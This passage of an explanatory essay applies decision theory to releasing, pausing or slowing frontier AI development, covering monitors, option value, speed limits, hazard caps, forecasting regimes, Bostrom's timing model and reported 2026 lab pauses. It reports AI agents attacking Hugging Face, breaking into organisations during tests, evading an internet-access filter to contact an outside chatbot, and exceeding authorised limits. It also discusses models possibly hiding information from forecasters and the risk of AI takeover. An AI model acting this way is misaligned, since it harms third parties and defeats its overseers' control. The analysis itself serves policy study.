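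When attacks are rare, such interruptions can far outnumber the attacks prevented. Suppose one task in 100,000 is malicious, and a monitor stops 95 percent of malicious tasks and 0.1 percent of legitimate ones. In 10 million tasks, it will stop 95 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate tasks, or about 105 legitimate tasks for every attack. The monitor is worth having if stopping an attack prevents more than about 105 times the loss that an interruption causes. That is almost certainly true for attacks that could shut down a hospital but may not be for minor misuse, which is an argument for restricting the most dangerous abilities rather than every related one.

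Withholding a model can also increase the risk that the developer is trying to reduce. Anyone could have discovered the two unknown flaws that Astra found, and OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers. If defenders get such a tool a year late, attackers have another year to use flaws that it would have found. Suppose that the annual chance of a disastrous attack is 3 percent and that giving defenders access lowers it to 2 percent. General release also helps attackers, which adds 2 points and brings the chance to 4 percent. A developer who has to choose between full release and none should therefore withhold the model, but giving access only to defenders is better than either. OpenAI's staged release follows this approach, although how much it helps depends on how quickly the company admits defenders and how well it keeps others out.

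If another company's model would make a catastrophe possible anyway, only the risk added by releasing this one should count against release. OpenAI's framework allows for this by letting the company relax its safeguards if another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The reasoning is sound for one company, but it can fail when several use it at once. Suppose two developers each have a model that would create a 1 percent risk, and an attacker needs only one of the models. If each developer expects the other to release, each will conclude that its own release adds no risk and go ahead, although they could have avoided the risk if both had held back. OpenAI's conditions partly prevent this by requiring it to confirm that the other release has actually happened, announce the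 change and keep its own safeguards stronger than its rival's.

The person who decides also rarely receives all of the gain B or bears all of the loss L. Suppose the developer with the 0.1 percent limit receives half the gain from release but would bear only 1 percent of the loss, because most of the victims would be strangers. Her private limit is 0.5/(0.5 + 9.99), or 4.8 percent, which is almost 50 times too high. Newman and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with margins for uncertainty.

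An outside regulator can err in the opposite direction. If the public blames her for every disaster but never notices a useful model that she blocked, she may act as though the benefit of release were only a tenth of its true value. She will then accept a risk of at most about 0.01 percent, and will refuse a model with a 0.05 percent risk even though the expected gain from releasing it is half a unit. Moving the decision from the company to the regulator therefore corrects one bias but may introduce another. If whoever decides publishes estimates of B, L and *p*, others can check whether they disagree about the benefits, the size of the harm or its probability.

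## Deciding whether to pause or slow development

A developer who chooses between releasing a model now and never releasing it needs only the probability of catastrophe. But often she can also wait, and what she learns in the meantime may change her decision. The option to wait matters most when she can't undo the release.

### When a step cannot be undone

Suppose a technology is safe with probability 0.9. If it is safe, it earns 10 units in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, it earns nothing and causes a single loss of 100 units as soon as anyone starts using it. Starting now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 units, and never starting is worth 0. If the developer waits one period for a perfect test and starts only if the technology is safe, she earns 10 units with probability 0.9 and loses nothing, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 units.

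A planner who replaced the uncertain payoff with its mean would start now. She would treat the technology as certain to yield 8 units, so she would expect to learn nothing from a test and would see waiting as a wasted period. The factory manager could safely plan on the mean because she could correct her output a month later, but no later action can undo the loss of 100 in this case.

The mean would give the right first step if the harm stopped when the developer withdrew the technology. Suppose a dangerous version loses 50 units in each period of use, and the first period shows her which version she has. The mean payoff from two periods of use is still 8, but she can now start and then stop if things go badly:

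| Plan | Value if the loss is permanent | Value if withdrawal stops the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 |
| Start now | 8 | 13 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 9 | 9 |

Economists first worked out this argument for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, quote a complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated a probabilistic phenomenon "as being deterministic". A wild valley can be flooded for a reservoir at any time, but the flooding can't be undone if people later come to value the wild valley more. A Maxwell School reading list summarises the result as saying that irreversible conversion of natural areas should be slower when their future value is uncertain. A second 1974 paper on the list, by Claude Henry, calls this "the irreversibility effect". The gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called *option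 value*.

Option value lowers the risk that the developer should accept. If she must choose now or never, she should start whenever the probability of danger is below 16.7 percent. If a perfect test will be available in one period, she should start at once only if that probability is below 9.1 percent.

The result also depends on the test's accuracy. Suppose it gives no false alarms but catches a share *c* of dangerous technologies. Waiting is then worth 9 − 10(1 − *c*), which is more than the 8 from starting now only if the test catches over 90 percent of dangerous technologies. Waiting is also worse than starting now if the test catches every dangerous technology but rejects more than one in nine safe ones. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, starting in the second period is worth 9 − 10 = −1, so she should not start then, and waiting is worth 0. A pause has no option value if nobody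 learns anything or builds any protection during it.

### Learning by doing and by waiting

Sometimes the only way to learn whether a technology is safe is to use it. Suppose the developer runs it at a tenth of full scale in the first period. She earns 1 unit if it is safe, loses 10 if it is dangerous, and learns which it is. If she then expands only when it is safe, the plan has an expected value of 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9 units. That is slightly less than the value of waiting for a free, perfect test but more than that of starting at full scale.

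*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator overseeing a firm that can increase the scale of a technology but never reduce it. Both learn as the scale grows and as time passes, and the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it tends to scale up too fast.

The proposed solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how fast she would expand the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. She makes that path the firm's upper limit, then raises or holds the limit as evidence arrives. In the two-period case, she would allow no use in the first period and full use in the second if the test found no danger.

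Suppose the firm bears only a tenth of the harm. Starting now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 units to the firm, and waiting is worth 9. Without a speed limit, it would start now. The limit raises society's expected gain from 8 to 9 by making the firm wait. If the firm privately discovered a danger that the test had missed, it would hold back voluntarily to avoid losing 10 units, and society would avoid losing 100.

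Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds in general. Under the adaptive speed limit, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from society's within the paper's assumptions. No tax or fixed cap can do better in the worst case. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later. A firm therefore can't gain by betting that she will abandon it.

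The guarantee has several conditions:

- The regulator and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is dangerous.
- The regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce a hard limit on it.
- The firm's interests push it towards too much risk. If it were liable for all the harm but received little of the benefit, it would go too slowly, and a speed limit couldn't make it go faster.
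- There is only one firm, so no rival can overtake it.

The proof protects society against what the regulator doesn't know about the firm, but not against her own mistakes about the technology. If she puts the probability of danger at 1 percent when the evidence supports 10 percent, she will set the limit too high. She also can't set the limit from a single forecast, because she has to know how each possible piece of evidence would change her estimate of the danger.

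### A cap on monthly risk

Instead of limiting scale, a regulator could limit the *hazard*, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that outside assessors with access to each leading AI company estimate its risk, and that the government enforce a cap. Its example cap is a 1 percent risk per company per month of human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

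A small monthly cap still permits a large total. If every company stays at the cap and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

| Period | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 16.5% | 41.9% |
| 30 months | 26.0% | 59.5% |

To keep the total risk from three companies below 10 percent over 30 months, each company's cap would have to be about 0.12 percent per month. A company that slows down but stays at its cap for longer also adds to the total, so a regulator who wants to limit total risk should set a budget for the whole period.

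The group got its 1 percent by working backwards from what it thought the United States could achieve alone. In its example, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this period carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent without letting China overtake. Spread over three companies, the 40 percent averages roughly 1 percent a month for each. The calculation estimates the risk that would remain under regulation and doesn't show how much risk is worth taking. The group says it is highly uncertain about these figures and calls the 1 percent threshold "enormously high".

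### How long would the safety research take?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on hazard and a limit on delay. His numbers are for a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimated from data.

In his model, an AI lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research, and safety research. Hazard comes from operating the current AI model and from building a stronger one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months.

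Gan sets the cap at 4.92 percent a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from just operating the final model would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet it. If all computing power goes into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 a rival would need to catch up.

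The 17.2 months depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan treated the AI Futures Project's proposed regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, then chose the productivity that reproduces the project's figures for the fall in risk, from 75 to 40 percent. At this "fitted" productivity, a month of research with the usual 5 percent of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

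Suppose that the true productivity is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the fitted value:

| Productivity relative to the fitted value | Minimum time for the research | Can it meet the 30-month limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.4 months | No |
| 1 (the mean) | 17.2 months | Yes |
| 1.5 | 11.5 months | Yes |

A regulator who plans on the mean productivity expects the research to finish almost 13 months before the limit, but it will miss the limit half the time. Planning on the mean time doesn't solve the problem, because that is 22.9 months, still well inside the limit. The mean time is longer than 17.2 months because low productivity adds more time than high productivity saves. If productivity were instead equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2 times the fitted value, its mean would be the same, but the research would take at most 21.5 months.

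The regulator therefore needs to know the probability that productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, the point at which the minimum time reaches 30 months. Even that threshold is too low, because it leaves no computing power for developing the final model. In Gan's workable plan, the lab spends 12 months entirely on safety research, then repeats the original 18 months of development. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This plan requires productivity of at least 0.69 of the fitted value.

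At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the fitted full-speed case. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, it could choose a plan under which they lose only 4.1 percent. Measuring the productivity of safety research could therefore prevent much of the loss to customers, even if it didn't change the best estimate.

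The minimum research time also depends on the assumed risk of developing at full speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. When he tests such figures, he lowers the cap in proportion, so his productivity limits stay the same. If the cap and the productivity of research were unchanged, a full-speed risk of 10 percent would cut the minimum research time from 17.2 months to about 6.

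The choice of rule determines what happens if safety research is less productive than forecast. Under Gan's version of the cap, the delay grows from 12 months at the fitted productivity to 25 months at half that level and 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix how a lab divides its computing power keep development on schedule but leave more risk if productivity falls short.

### Pausing and resuming on a forecast

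To apply a hazard cap, someone must estimate the hazard. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes assigning this to a group of AI systems run by a government agency or its contractor. The systems would have read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a lab continued as planned.

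The forecasts have to be precise enough to settle a bet. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to software developers before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The event is a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model contributing substantially.

If the forecast probability of disaster rises above a threshold, the lab has to pause. It can resume once the forecast probability of disaster after resumption has fallen for a fixed period, so that work doesn't stop and start every week when the forecast hovers around the threshold. Most existing rules take effect only after a model shows a dangerous ability, but this one could take effect earlier.

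Abaluck leaves the threshold for separate analysis. His only clear case is a risk of extinction above 10 percent within the next year, which he says would require immediate action. The AI Futures Project's example cap on existential risk, 1 percent a month, would allow an annual risk of 11.4 percent from one company and 30.4 percent from three. The cap would therefore permit a risk close to or above Abaluck's example of an emergency, though the comparison is loose because existential risk covers more than extinction.

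Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, so a threshold on the forecast of risk without a pause isn't enough to decide. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a pause a loss of 5. The pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than half a percentage point. Cutting the risk from 2 to 1 percent would therefore justify a pause, but cutting it from 12 to 11.8 percent, because most of the danger comes from labs abroad, would not. Abaluck agrees that the effect of a pause matters more than the risk without one, but he uses the simpler forecast because the effect depends heavily on the details of the regulation.

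He also suggests that a regulator might combine several risks by taking the largest. That would understate the danger, since two independent risks of 6 percent give an 11.6 percent chance of at least one disaster. A regulator could instead ask for a forecast of that combined chance.

The forecasts would be difficult to check because a forecast above the threshold stops the work, so nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. Abaluck therefore wants to test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates, test scores and minor security failures, and to add human superforecasters until the AI systems match them. As with ForecastBench, success on common events is limited evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones. Labs or their models might also hide information from the forecasters. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties for labs but accepts that nobody can entirely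 prevent models from doing so.

### Lost benefits

Delay can also cause irreversible losses, because people who die waiting for a cure don't benefit when it arrives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. Launching it at once increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

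This calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows waiting, each year of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, while people continue to die of other causes. If *p* is the initial risk, *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

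or zero if this is negative. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these waits in years:

| Share of risk removed per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 80% | Launch once risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 69% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 13.8 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.0% |

The last column gives the acceptable risk, which is the level at which another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than would be lost to ordinary deaths during that year. It doesn't depend on the initial risk. It is lower when safety work progresses faster, because each year of waiting then reduces the risk more.

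These limits are far higher than most people would accept, largely because the model counts only people alive today and treats every extra year of life as equally valuable. Bostrom finds that giving later years less weight usually lengthens the wait, while a better quality of life after launch shortens it. He leaves future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper showed very long delays could be best if those generations count and delay lowers existential risk. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent.

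Someone who rejects Bostrom's values can still use his point that waiting has downsides. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them.

### Early or late?

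Bostrom thinks most of the benefit would come from a short pause after a system capable of AGI exists but before its full release. Researchers could then study the real system and use its abilities in their work. He expects the gains to be fastest in the first weeks or months and to slow after about a year. In his models, the best pause at this stage often lasts a few months to a few years.

When tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, he recommends launching soon if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it fails, rather than fixing a launch date in advance. This is the two-period case with repeated and imperfect tests. As in control theory, where an action can also produce information, the decision maker has to plan for what she will learn.

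In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start, when it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. An early pause works best because the knowledge gained protects every later model. If, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is month 9.2. A pause then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

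The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether safety research on today's models will work on much stronger ones. Another problem with a late pause is that the models may become too dangerous before it begins. In the same variant of Gan's scenario, but with a looser cap of 15 percent a month, both promises can be kept only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8.

### How a pause can add risk

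Models already in use still pose a danger during a pause in development. In Gan's scenario, a pause that leaves safety research at its usual share lowers total risk only if it starts before month 15.9. After that, the current model is so dangerous, and so little development remains for the research to make safer, that pausing adds more risk than the research removes.

Slowing down also adds risk if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. In that case, reserving most computing power for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring labs to use only older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points. These are worst-case results, but they show that slower development isn't always the cautious choice.

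Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both warn that computing power built up during a pause could lead to a sudden burst of progress afterwards. In Gan's model, that burst can lower the risk, because the lab passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. This result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger of building stronger models. If the danger grows faster than the speed, the burst could raise the risk instead.

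Rivals limit how long one country can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because Chinese companies learn from American models, so a pause would slow them too. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the leader can pause for about 12 months before its rival overtakes it, whether full-speed development would take 18 months or 36. The model's settings already include a 12-month catch-up time, so this result doesn't independently support the estimate.

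Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to secret or military projects, a pause that came too early could discredit later ones, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He thinks these problems are less likely if a leading company pauses by using up part of its lead than if a government imposes a ban, because the company's pause ends when a competitor catches up. This also means the company can't pause for long in a close race.

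Some of the benefit of a pause is available without one. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while development continues at full speed. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, a 75 percent risk falls to 51 percent and a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply option value to government. They advise against heavy regulation now but want governments to build the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This approach works only if the evidence arrives before the irreversible step and the government can act on it in time.

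### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, as it announced in August, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

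OpenAI went further in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On September 28, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

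Both companies paused after their systems had crossed boundaries, and the reported reasons don't include a forecast that passed a threshold. Anthropic paused particular kinds of testing and training. OpenAI's September pause was much broader. It also restricted the use of existing models, which addressed a danger that a pause in training alone would leave in place.

Incidents are a useful trigger for a pause when small failures come before large ones, and such pauses are easy to reverse. But pauses triggered by incidents offer no protection against a danger whose first visible failure is the catastrophe, the case Abaluck's forecasts are meant to cover.

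OpenAI says it will resume training only when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place. Like its test for releasing a model, that condition sets no numerical limit on risk. For Anthropic, a longer pause may depend on its competitors. In February, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead. By September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for a slower pace across the industry. Gan cites him as saying this could provide a year or two for safety research and testing.
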